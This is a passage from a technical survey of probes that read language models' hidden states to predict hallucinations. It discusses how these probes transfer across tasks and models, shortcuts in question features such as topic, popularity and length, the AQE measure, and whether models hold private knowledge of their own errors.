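The type of classifier matters less. A linear probe trained by gradient descent transfers to the other task as well as SAPLMA does. Exact least squares does poorly, probably because it overfits.

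### How the marking rule changes the result

The table below shows results for one kind of probe, a middle-layer SAPLMA trained on AlignScore, under two measures of quality at test time. SciQ contains science questions, and PubmedQA contains biomedical research questions with long answers.

| Test set and measure | Same dataset | Mixture of others | Several, other task | One, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
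| SciQ, AlignScore | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| SciQ, LLM judge | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA, AlignScore | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| TriviaQA, LLM judge | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| PubmedQA, AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| PubmedQA, LLM judge | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

A probe trained on summaries loses almost half its performance on SciQ when measured with AlignScore, but very little when measured with the judge. On TriviaQA, it loses about half by both measures. On PubmedQA, the judge's scores suggest full transfer from one summarisation dataset and almost none from several, which is hard to explain except by noise.

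AlignScore gives low scores to PubmedQA answers that say only yes or no, so a probe can do well partly by recognising such answers. A probe trained on the judge's labels scored −0.08 on PubmedQA when evaluated with AlignScore, even without any distribution shift, so the judge and AlignScore evidently measure different things.

In a small check, one of the researchers compared pairs of answers to test how well AlignScore and the judge matched human preference, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Both scored at least 0.80 on SciQ. On XSum, a set of news summaries, AlignScore scored 0.32 and the judge 0.52, with wide error margins. The apparent failure on long answers may therefore be partly due to poor labels.

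### Supplied documents and hallucination neurons

RAGTruth contains human-annotated question answering, summaries and descriptions of structured data, all based on supplied text. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, using LLaMA-2 7B. SAPLMA's AUROC fell from 0.749 to 0.552, and logistic regression's fell from 0.795 to 0.514.

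The detectors' RAGTruth scores came partly from identifying the task, since error rates differ greatly between the dataset's three tasks. Within a single task, logistic regression scored only 0.64 to 0.69, so the real loss from transfer is smaller than it looks.

The method used to calculate AUROC may also exaggerate the loss. Several of the paper's AUROCs for logistic regression match its average recall to four digits, as they would if the researchers had computed AUROC from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. The low F1 scores on SQuAD suggest that the probe gave nearly all answers the same label, so a better cut-off might have recovered some of the performance.

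Detectors without trained weights can have the same problem. ReDeEP combines attention to the supplied text with changes made by the feed-forward layers, using settings that researchers tune on labelled data. On the Dolly dataset, it scored 0.622 when tuned on Dolly and 0.501 when tuned on RAGTruth.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tests whether individual feed-forward neurons that predict hallucinations in one domain also predict them in others. Earlier work had found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons were enough to predict hallucinations on general-knowledge questions. Vaddi and Vaddi selected neurons separately for general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and code, in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Classifiers using these neurons had an average AUROC of 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. They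 transferred best between law and science, with average AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.722 in the two directions.

Some classifiers did much worse than chance. In Nemotron-4B, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgement, which Orgad and colleagues' measure would have converted to 0.790. The researchers suggest that the same neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in another. But this classifier scored only 0.563 on code itself, so it had learned little about errors in code that could be reversed in another domain. Some of the tests were also very small, with as few as 26 answers.

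Another explanation is that the classifiers partly detect which answer the model chose. In several domains, the model chooses between fixed answers, such as whether or not a piece of code is vulnerable. If its errors are mostly false alarms (wrong "yes" answers) in one domain and mostly misses (wrong "no" answers) in another, neurons that reflect a "yes" answer would predict errors in the first domain and correct answers in the second.

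### Evidence for a shared signal

Marks and Tegmark found that a direction learned from statements about cities also worked on statements about translations, and they argue that models represent truth along a common direction. In *Truth Is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) report two relevant directions. One tracks truth in both plain and negated statements, while the other's relation to truth reverses when a statement is negated. They suggest that earlier probes failed on negated statements because a probe trained only on plain statements mixes the two directions.

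These results concern simple statements that the researchers supplied. They are compatible with poor transfer to a model's own answers, since a model can represent whether "Paris is in France" is true without representing whether its own arithmetic is right. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, the direction derived from prepared answers performed close to chance on answers the model wrote itself.

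*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai et al., 2026) reports transfer between tasks that differ more. Its detector blanks out two words of the prompt at a time and measures how the model's preference between its own answer and an alternative changes. It then deletes the most influential words and repeats this. A logistic regression combines these changes with features from the hidden states. The researchers trained it on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic.

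| Model | Trained on TriviaQA, tested on DROP | Trained and tested on DROP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.709 | 0.919 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.852 | 0.968 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.705 | 0.907 |

All three detectors are well above chance, and the result for Mistral is strong. But the paper doesn't report a score for token probabilities on the same transfer, so it is unclear whether the detector beats the baseline that explained most of the transfer in Orgad and colleagues' test. The TriviaQA task was also unusual because the model had to choose between the reference answer and a prepared wrong one, so one of the two candidates the detector compared was always right.

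### What improves transfer

Training on varied data improved transfer for Stacey and colleagues' middle-layer SAPLMA probe on short answers and for Kadavath and colleagues' predictor on GSM8K. But Azizian and colleagues saw performance drop sharply when they trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh. A larger design, with 16 small networks and a module that selects among them for each answer, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets, even when they tuned the larger design's settings on the test task.

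Azizian and colleagues read different layers and tokens than Stacey and colleagues did, which may explain some of the disagreement between their results. Training on more varied data sometimes reduces the loss in performance on new tasks, but a probe trained on the target task usually still does better. Probes trained to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness transferred better than correctness probes trained on a single dataset.

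Measuring how hidden states change when the prompt is altered can also improve transfer. Tong and colleagues trained detectors on questions that ask which of two scientists fits a description, then tested them on athletes, musicians and buildings. Some detectors used only the ordinary hidden states, while others also used the changes caused by blanking out words. The added features raised the AUROC on the new subjects from 0.854 to 0.896 for Llama, from 0.695 to 0.832 for Mistral and from 0.627 to 0.829 for Qwen. The gains on new questions about scientists were smaller, at 0.016, 0.018 and 0.091 respectively. This method needs many extra passes through the model and an alternative answer for comparison.

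In Vaddi and Vaddi's tests, asking the model to reason step by step raised the average within-domain AUROC from 0.783 to 0.806 and changed which neurons the classifiers selected. Those scores don't show whether step-by-step reasoning improves transfer.

A new cut-off can control how often a system accepts wrong answers, but this has a drawback. Azizian and colleagues used conformal prediction, which sets the cut-off from labelled examples so that a chosen error rate holds for new examples of the same kind. They aimed to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task, using labelled examples from the other tasks.

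| Cut-off | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 52% |
| Standard conformal | 25% | 56% |
| Conformal, designed for several tasks | 9% | 24% |

The standard method meets the target on average, but its rate is 47% or more in a fifth of the tests. The more cautious method rejects about three quarters of the correct answers.

Labelled examples from the target task would make the cut-off more reliable, but changing the cut-off, like recalibrating, leaves a poor ranking unchanged. A few labels can reveal a reversed signal only if the reversal is extreme, because the AUROC of random scores has a standard deviation of 0.19 with five right and five wrong answers, compared with 0.06 with 50 of each. With that many labels, it may be better to train a new probe, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got good results from 160 labelled questions.

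Stacey and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no target labels. It trusts the probe less when a hidden state is far from those in the training data. Let $R$ be the rank of that distance among the training distances, on a scale from 0 to 1. The answer's probability then gets the weight

$$W=\min(R+0.5,\;1)$$

and the probe gets the rest. At $R=0.2$ the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and from $R=0.5$ the probe has no influence. The method compares ranks within the whole test set, so it can't score answers one at a time without some adjustment.

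For Llama's short answers, this combination scored 0.66 on the training dataset, 0.61 after training on a mixture, and 0.57 after each larger shift, the same as the answer's probability alone. The method therefore doesn't make the probe transfer to very different tasks, but it avoids the loss in score from using the probe there. On long answers, it lowered the in-distribution score from 0.32 to 0.20 because the answer's probability was uninformative.

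### Another model's text and another model's hidden states

Obeso and colleagues found that a probe can detect invented entities in text written by another model, with AUROCs within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on its own model's text. The probe's own model reads the text and computes the hidden states, so the probe is still applied to vectors from the network it was trained on. In *CHORD*, detectors trained on one model's raw hidden states were applied to those of a different model, and their AUROCs were 0.47 to 0.52.

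The order of the entries in a hidden state has no fixed meaning across models. Suppose a second model produces the same hidden states as in the two-number example, but with the two entries swapped. A probe with the original weights would compute $5h_2-4h_1$ instead of $5h_1-4h_2$, and its AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.06, although the hidden states contain the same information. Retraining the probe on the second model would restore its AUROC to 1. Real models differ in more complicated ways, and their hidden states often have different lengths.

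*CHORD* looks for a signal that remains useful despite these differences. It spreads each model's entries over a vector of a common length, divides the vector into blocks, and describes how the blocks relate across tokens and layers. During training, it repeatedly holds out one of the source models to favour features that work on new ones. The researchers trained it on two families of models and tested it on a third. Its average AUROC for the Llama and Qwen models was 0.79 to 0.83, compared with 0.51 to 0.52 for SAPLMA and 0.69 to 0.72 for semantic entropy. The training and test questions came from the same seven benchmarks, so these results show transfer to new models but not to new tasks.

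The reason the method works is less clear. Distances between hidden states don't depend on the order of the entries, which could make them comparable across models. But in the paper's simpler tests, the features were averages of the hidden states, with the distances used only as weights. The best form of those features still reached 0.69 to 0.73 on unseen models.

Probes may need less adjustment to work on closely related models. Ghasemabadi and Niu's head worked on larger models in the same family, and Duan repaired probes after a model update by aligning the new hidden states with the old ones. If a model's hidden states are unavailable, an open-weight model can process its text, and a probe can use the open-weight model's hidden states instead.

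## Shortcuts in questions and answers

A probe will transfer badly if it has learned about its training questions instead of about the model. Hidden states contain information about a question's topic, form and wording, and any of these can predict whether the answer will be right within one dataset. Such a feature is called a shortcut because it predicts correctness without reflecting what the model knows.

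Suppose a model answers 100 science questions and 100 history questions, and gets 90% of the science and 20% of the history right. A classifier that recognises only the topic gives every science answer a score of 0.9 and every history answer 0.2. There are 110 right answers and 90 wrong ones, which make 9,900 pairs:

- In 7,200 pairs, the right answer is about science and the wrong one about history, so the classifier orders them correctly.
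- In 2,500 pairs, both answers are on the same topic and tie.
- In 200 pairs, the order is reversed.

With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 8,450/9,900, or 0.85. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.125, compared with about 0.25 for always predicting the average. None of these measures shows that the classifier can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones within either topic, where its AUROC is 0.5.

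The topic is still useful for some decisions, such as sending all history questions to a better model. But if the original model is usually right about Abraham Lincoln, a classifier that relies on topic will reject its answers about Lincoln along with its other history answers.

### Known shortcuts

Real models can be much more accurate on some subjects than on others. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on questions about four subjects. On the 296 questions about facts from before its training cutoff, the model got 77% right on history, 62% on culture, 29% on science and 27% on cinema. Predicting whether its answers to those questions are correct from the subject alone gives an AUROC of 0.73.

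The type of question matters too, because some types are easier to guess. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, report that LLaMA-3-8B got 73% of the yes-or-no questions in the Mintaka dataset right, but only 40% of those that ask for a number. The yes-or-no questions in BioASQ similarly helped Kossen and colleagues' semantic entropy probes score very well, even at early layers. A high score that early may mean the probes relied on a shortcut, since recalling a fact usually takes more layers.

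Incomplete answer keys create a shortcut by marking some correct answers wrong. One question in ParaRel, a set of factual questions, is what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in. Only "physics" is marked correct, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. Many questions about people's fields have the same flaw, so a probe can learn to give every question of that type a low score. That would raise its AUROC on ParaRel and lower it on a corrected version.

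Popularity is harder to classify because it is a property of the question that also affects what the model knows. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorted questions by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. LLaMA-3-8B got 5% right in the least popular group and 52% in the most popular. With equal numbers of questions from those two groups, predicting correctness from popularity alone gives an AUROC of 0.79.

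Cheang and colleagues also divided the wrong answers by whether they came from an association with the subject, as when a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he lived for years. They blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. A large change means that the error came from such an association. These errors made up 1% of all answers in the least popular group and 14% in the most popular. Detectors separated them poorly from right answers, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69, but scored 0.86 to 0.93 on the other errors. A detector that mostly measures how familiar the subject is would produce this pattern.

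Dates can reveal which questions a model is likely to miss. Nearly all of Kazei's questions about events after the training cutoff name a year. Qwen3-1.7B got 20% of these questions right, compared with 47% of those about earlier events. A classifier given only the question told the two groups apart with 94% to 95% accuracy.

The length of an answer can also be a shortcut. *HalluCXR (2026)*, a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, found that a classifier using only response length had an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence and two facts about the query raised it only to 0.858. But length did worse than chance on narrow questions with uniformly short answers. *The Illusion of Progress* found that on ordinary factual questions, the average length of several sampled answers scored 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. Semantic entropy did only slightly better, at 0.77 and 0.73.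 An LLM judge labeled the answers' correctness, so the result doesn't depend on ROUGE's bias against long answers.

Longer responses also contain more claims that could be false. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. A constant error rate per claim could produce the same rise. If each claim had an independent 10% chance of being false, 27% of responses with three claims and 85% of responses with eighteen would contain an error.

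The format of an answer can also reveal its label, most obviously when refusals count as wrong answers. Llama 3.2 3B refused to answer 63% of the questions in Kazei's sample from PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity.

### The Approximate Question-side Effect

Nobody can list every shortcut in a dataset, so Seo and colleagues tried to measure their combined effect. Their measure, the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), is the score of a classifier that sees the question but has no access to the model under study:

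1. LLaMA-3-8B answers a set of questions, and each answer gets a correctness label.
2. A small neural network learns to predict the labels from LLaMA's hidden state just before the answer.
3. Sentence-BERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, turns each question into a vector. A second network of the same design learns to predict the same labels from these vectors. Its score is the AQE.
4. Subtracting the AQE from the first network's score gives an estimate of how much the model's own information contributes.

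If $h$ is the hidden state and $e$ the encoder's vector, the estimate is

$$A_{\text{model}} \approx A(h) - A(e)$$

where $A$ is the AUROC. The encoder is too small to store many facts, so Seo and colleagues assume that it can use only general features of the question, such as its topic and type. They also assume that its vectors describe those features about as well as LLaMA's hidden states do.

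The table gives AUROCs on a scale of 0 to 100. In the tests on new topics, the training and test questions share no topics. The Explain dataset contains requests to describe a person, place or work, and the other dataset has short answers.

| Test | Probe | Encoder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same topics | 88.76 | 82.61 | 6.15 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 70.34 | 57.55 | 12.79 |
| Explain, same topics | 84.68 | 69.40 | 15.28 |
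| Explain, new topics | 68.55 | 61.89 | 6.66 |

The first row seriously weakens 88.76 as evidence that LLaMA represents its own knowledge, because a tiny encoder with no access to LLaMA achieves most of that score. On new topics, the encoder does only slightly better than chance, and the probe's score drops by 18 points.

Seo and colleagues conclude that probes use more of the model's own information when shortcuts are weaker, based on the larger difference on new topics. The results for LLaMA-3-70B on ParaRel seem to support this, with the difference growing from 3.9 points to 15.4 (the paper reports 2.9 instead of 3.9, but this doesn't match its scores). On Explain, however, the difference shrinks by more than half.

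### Problems with the subtraction

AUROC can't exceed 100, so a point gained near the top is harder to get than one gained near the middle. On ParaRel's original topics, the encoder scores 17.4 points below 100, and the probe makes up 35% of that difference. On new topics, the encoder scores 42.5 points below 100, and the probe makes up 30%. By this measure, the model's contribution is slightly smaller on new topics.

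A simple case shows how far the subtraction can mislead. Suppose the question and the model provide independent signals, each normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, and the probe combines them as well as possible. The AUROCs then don't add up, but these squares do:

$$[\Phi^{-1}(A)]^2 = [\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{question}})]^2 + [\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{model}})]^2$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the AUROCs are on a scale from 0 to 1. For ParaRel's original topics, this gives 1.47 = 0.88 + 0.59, so the model's signal alone would have an AUROC of 0.78. On new topics, it would have an AUROC of 0.69. The difference between probe and encoder would have doubled while the model's signal became weaker. Real signals won't meet these assumptions exactly, but the example shows that a larger difference doesn't necessarily mean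 that the model contributes more.

The two sources of information also overlap. Suppose a probe detects whether LLaMA has recalled a fact, and LLaMA recalls facts mainly about famous people. An encoder that recognises famous names will predict many of the same successes, and after the subtraction all of these will be attributed to the question.

Seo and colleagues describe AQE as a special case of Shapley analysis, which divides a joint result among its causes. A full Shapley value averages over two orders, adding the model's information to the question's and adding the question's to the model's. AQE uses only the first order. In the example with independent signals, the model's share would be 17 points with both orders and 6 with only the first. But the full calculation isn't possible for real probes, because nobody has a way to isolate the model's information and measure its AUROC alone.

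The choice of encoder can lead to overestimating or underestimating LLaMA's self-knowledge. If Sentence-BERT misses a feature that LLaMA represents, such as the number of steps a question requires, the subtraction wrongly counts that feature as self-knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used an embedding model with 8 billion parameters instead, and found that probes on the answering model had only a small advantage on factual questions and none on mathematics. However, a larger encoder may itself store more facts, and some of its success could come from those facts.

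Overlap makes the model's contribution look too small and a weak encoder makes it look too large, so the difference in scores is neither an upper nor a lower limit on that contribution. The encoder's score is still a useful baseline because it shows that a classifier without access to the model can reach 82.61, whether or not the scores are additive.

Seo and colleagues also compared the probe with token probabilities. They told LLaMA to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. This average scored 69.2 on ParaRel's original topics and 73.1 on the new ones, where it beat the probe's 70.3. Adding it to the probe raised the probe's score on new topics to 76.1.

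### Controls for a probe study

No single control deals with every shortcut, because each leaves some of them in place.

| Control | What it tests for | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers given only the text or its length | Visible features that predict correctness | Features the classifier is too weak to find |
| Different topics in training and testing | Success rates specific to a topic | Shortcuts that work on every topic |
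| Labels shuffled within groups | Success rates specific to a group | Shortcuts inside a group |
| Matching on a known feature, or adjusting for it | That feature | Features nobody thought of |
| Right and wrong answers to the same question | All differences between questions | The wording and length of the answers |

Kazei's study shows why the first control should be standard. It compared probes at the end of the prompt with four classifiers that used word frequencies, other features of the question such as its length, and labels for its subject and expected difficulty. It reports the probe's accuracy minus that of the best of the four. For Qwen3-1.7B on Kazei's own questions, this difference was 2.4 points, within the variation between test folds. On obscure facts from before the cutoff, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the best text classifier.

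The probe for Llama 3.2 3B clearly detected more than shortcuts in the text. On samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it beat the best text classifier by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA. The margins for Qwen3-1.7B were 4.4 and 9.6. Size doesn't explain the difference between the models, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model but had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Refusals explain little of it, since Llama's margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points after Kazei removed the refusals.

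None of the four text classifiers was a pretrained encoder like Seo and colleagues', which might have recognised famous names and narrowed Llama's margin. But popularity should also help predict Qwen's success, and Qwen's probe gained much less. Kazei suggests that Llama's training to avoid factual errors explains the difference. Testing this would require changing the training while keeping the model family the same.

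Testing a probe on new topics is stricter than testing it on randomly held-out questions. When moved between Kazei's questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, Kazei's Llama probes kept 81% of their margin over always guessing the more common label, while the Qwen and Gemma probes kept none. Near-duplicate questions also need to stay on the same side of a split. Kazei wrote questions from templates without ensuring this, so some near-duplicates could be in both the training and test data. Kirin found a related error in an earlier paper, whose results were inflated because examples built from the same source item appeared in both sets.

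Shuffling all the labels shows how well a probe can do by chance. Kazei's shuffled-label test showed that a margin of around one point is no evidence of a signal, partly because the probe's score is taken from the best of 29 layers. But shuffling all the labels also destroys every shortcut, so it can't show whether the probe relied on one.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) solves this by shuffling labels within groups. Its probes read states from different positions in a chain of reasoning, and success rates differ between positions. The control shuffles the labels at each position separately, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only each position's success rate. Applied to the science and history example, this control would score about 0.85. A probe trained on the real labels that also scored 0.85 would have learned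 nothing beyond the topic. The paper subtracts the control's AUROC from that of the probe trained on the real labels, so its measure has the same ceiling problem as AQE.

Researchers who suspect that a detector relies on a particular feature can test it on outputs in which that feature barely varies. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a detector that reads hidden states had AUROCs between 0.955 and 0.980 within each of four groups of outputs with similar lengths. Length therefore explains little of that detector's success, though topic or wording could still explain more of it. The AUROC was 0.865 among the longest tenth of outputs, but that group had only 31 outputs.

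Another way is to remove the feature's effect statistically. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests whether a confidence score based on the first token of the answer merely tracks length. Wrong answers tend to be longer and less confident, which makes the two correlate even if length has no separate effect. The study therefore calculates the correlation that remains after accounting for correctness. With $x$ for confidence, $y$ for length and $z$ for correctness, it is

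$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

On PopQA, the correlations for three models weakened from between −0.13 and −0.16 to between −0.02 and −0.04, leaving almost no length effect. On TriviaQA, the correlations for Llama and Mistral weakened only from about −0.24 to −0.18, so the score still partly depends on length.

Adjusting a probe for popularity may also remove part of the signal it was supposed to measure, because popularity is one reason a model answers correctly. Length is usually safer to adjust for. Adjusting for prompt length lowered the AUROC of Di Cicco's code probe by only 0.015.

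Comparing answers to the same question removes the need to list the question's features. *Inside-Out* (2025) bases its measure of a model's knowledge on such comparisons.

Xi and colleagues' probe ranked answers to the same question well above chance on every dataset. Counting how often each answer appeared among ten samples worked about as well, but the probe takes less compute because it needs only one answer. In Kirin's same-question test, a fine-tuned language model that read only the text did about as well as the probe, so studies that compare answers to the same question still need a text baseline.

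## Whether the probes read the model's own knowledge

A probe can predict a model's errors without reading anything specific to that model, because some questions are hard for every model and any capable reader can learn to recognise them. A hidden state contains private information only if it predicts the model's errors better than an outside predictor can, such as a classifier that reads the text or a probe on another model's hidden states. On one set of factual questions, a small text encoder came within about 6 points of the probe on the model's own hidden states. Large language models are stronger outside predictors because they can answer many of the questions themselves.

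### Two models predicting each other's errors

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own correctness and each other's on MMLU in *Generalized Correctness Models*. Each predictor is an entire language model, not a probe, fine-tuned with LoRA on about 10,000 graded examples. It reads either the question alone or the question and the answer, and gives the probability of "yes" when asked about correctness. The table gives AUROCs on about 3,500 test questions.

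| Predictor | Model that answered | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen predicts Llama's errors better than Llama does, by a wide margin when the predictor is given the answer. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the right answers, and conclude that models have little or no special knowledge of whether their own answers are correct.

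However, a stronger predictor can hide a small private advantage. Subtracting the average of the two cross-prediction scores from the average of the two self-prediction scores allows for this, because each model's strength as a predictor then counts equally on both sides. By this measure, self-prediction leads by about 0.01 from the question alone and trails by about 0.02 with the answer included. Two pairs of smaller models also show small leads from the question alone, of 0.005 and 0.009. But Qwen2.5-7B's prediction of its own errors scores 0.719 in one of the paper's tables and 0.730 in another, so leads of this size could be noise.

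If no predictor is trained for the task, the strongest model best predicts which answers are correct, even when another model wrote them. Qwen3-8B ranked Mistral-7B's answers with an AUROC of 0.844, while Mistral-7B ranked its own with an AUROC of 0.633.

Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models. This predictor had an AUROC of 0.890 on Llama3.1-8B's answers, compared with 0.857 for a Qwen3-8B trained on that model's answers alone. It was trained on eight times as many graded answers, which may account for some of the lead. But it also scored 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, whose answers were not in its training data, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's answers. In a version given only the chosen option, hiding the name of the answering model lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what the predictor learned therefore applies to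 many models. Kapoor and colleagues had earlier found a similar result, with Mistral 7B predicting LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 7B did.

Ghasemabadi and Niu infer that correctness signals are intrinsic to generation because their prediction head outperforms external judges, but an external judge can do much better when it is trained on the answering model's record of right and wrong answers. On the other hand, a model fine-tuned to output "yes" or "no" may fail to use a private signal that a probe could find in its middle layers.

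### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues tested whether a model's own hidden states predict its correctness better than another model's do. They used linear probes at the last token of the question to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B would answer correctly. The probes read hidden states from the model itself, from the other two, or from an embedding model. On the full test sets, probes on another model's states did about as well as probes on the model's own states for Llama and Qwen. On mathematics, this held for Gemma too.

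They argue that agreement between the models hides the private signal. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, models A and B are both right on 40 and both wrong on 40, only A is right on 10, and only B is right on the other 10. Suppose also that each model's hidden state shows whether that model will be right, and nothing else. A probe on A's states predicts A's success perfectly. A probe on B's states can learn only whether B will be right, but this still predicts A's success with an AUROC of 0.80. On the 20 questions where the models disagree, the probe on B's states is always wrong about A, so its AUROC falls to 0, while the probe on A's states still has an AUROC of 1.

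Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained their probes on all questions but scored them on the questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. Retraining the probes on those questions would make the test uninformative, because one model's success would always mean the other's failure. In the example, a probe retrained on B's states would learn to reverse B's signal and predict A's success perfectly.

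On factual questions, probes on the model's own states now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. When the test added Qwen-3-32B as another outside model, the three original models' leads were 0.015 to 0.034 averaged over layers and 0.030 to 0.081 at the best layer. There was no lead on MATH, and the outside probes usually did better on GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems.

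The published leads and percentages together imply that the models' own probes had layer-averaged AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the factual disagreements. The private signal thus gives a small advantage on questions where every probe performs close to chance.

Selecting on disagreement can also create a lead for a model with no private information. In the example, suppose A's states contain nothing about A's success. The probe on A then scores 0.5 on the disagreements while the probe on B still scores 0, so A appears to have an advantage although only B's states contain a signal. A lead suggests that at least one model has private information, but it doesn't show which one, and its size combines the effects of both.

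Ashuach and colleagues also consider the objection that disagreements are simply harder questions. They reply that harder questions would lower all probes' scores equally, whereas the outside probes' scores fell more. But a reversed signal would also lower the outside probes' scores more, so this reply doesn't rule out the distortion. The best outside probes still scored about 0.48 to 0.56, so any reversal was mild.

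Marking errors are a further problem. If both models answer correctly but string matching marks one answer wrong because of its wording, the question counts as a disagreement. The subset of disagreements therefore probably has a higher rate of wrong labels than the full set of questions, which could make every probe look weaker.

### Recall, truth and the model's verdict

The lead on factual questions is near zero in early layers and becomes reliable from about layer 10 to 15. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the signal comes from retrieving facts from memory. Two models of similar size may store different facts, but a problem with many steps is likely to be hard for both. Familiar names also matter. When the researchers replaced each factual question with a sentence that listed only its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of the margin by which their AUROC had exceeded chance.

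Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states mainly reflect this kind of recall rather than whether the answer is true. Their detectors did poorly on errors caused by a strong association with the subject, such as saying Barack Obama was born in Chicago. On these errors, probes on LLaMA-3-8B's internal states had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.69. The lowest AUROCs, 0.48 and 0.49, came from detectors using the subject's popularity and token probability.

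Training LLaMA to refuse gave a similar result. It refused 82% of new questions of the same kind after training on 1,000 errors without a strong association, but only 33% after training on 1,000 errors with a strong association.

Even 0.69 isn't clear evidence that the states contain information about truth, because of how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They counted an error as associated if blocking attention to the subject changed the model's output more than it did for the average right answer. Every associated error is therefore above that cut-off, while many right answers are below it. If half the right answers were below it and the rest had the same distribution of association strengths as the errors, a probe could score 0.75 just by rating answers with stronger associations as more likely to be errors.

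Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors overall, but about 29% for the most popular subjects. A detector that measures whether the model is recalling knowledge would still catch many mistakes, but it would be less useful on the subjects people ask about most.

The signal could also reflect the model's own opinion of its answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters:

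1. Each model answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors several times.
2. Lu picked one right and one wrong answer to each question, and asked the model in a separate prompt whether it believed each answer was correct.
3. Lu kept the pairs for which the model gave both verdicts with at least 70% probability.
4. Lu computed the difference between the mean hidden states of right and wrong answers, without using the verdicts.
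5. Lu applied the direction from mathematics to films, and the reverse, but only to answers on which the verdict was mistaken.

For example, the model might endorse the wrong answer that 14 × 14 is 197. A direction that tracks truth should rank this answer below a right answer that the model rejects. In all eight tests, the direction instead tended to rank wrong, endorsed answers above right, rejected ones, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874 for ranking them in that order. The hidden states came from the end of the answer, before the model saw the request for a verdict.

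Lu also built a direction meant to cancel out the verdict, by comparing right and wrong answers separately within the endorsed answers and within the rejected ones. It also ranked the cases in the wrong order on average in all eight tests. But both directions are differences of means, and a classifier that corrects for correlated entries might separate truth from the verdict better. The tests also cover only cases where the verdict is confident and wrong, so a direction that fails them can still predict correctness well on ordinary answers, where the verdict is often right.

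### Knowledge missing from the answers

Other studies conclude that a model can represent the right answer and still give a wrong one. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one that a probe at the exact answer tokens scored highest. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on trivia, arithmetic and Winobias. The gains reached 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer.

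The results for those groups overstate the benefit. When a model gives the same wrong answer most of the time, a majority vote is always wrong, so no other way of choosing an answer can do worse. The gain over all questions is a fairer measure, and the gain was small on questions the model usually got right.

*Inside-Out* gives a formal definition of knowledge that doesn't depend on a single answer. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$ to question $q$. For a scoring method $S$, the model's knowledge is the share of pairs that $S$ puts in the right order:

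$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

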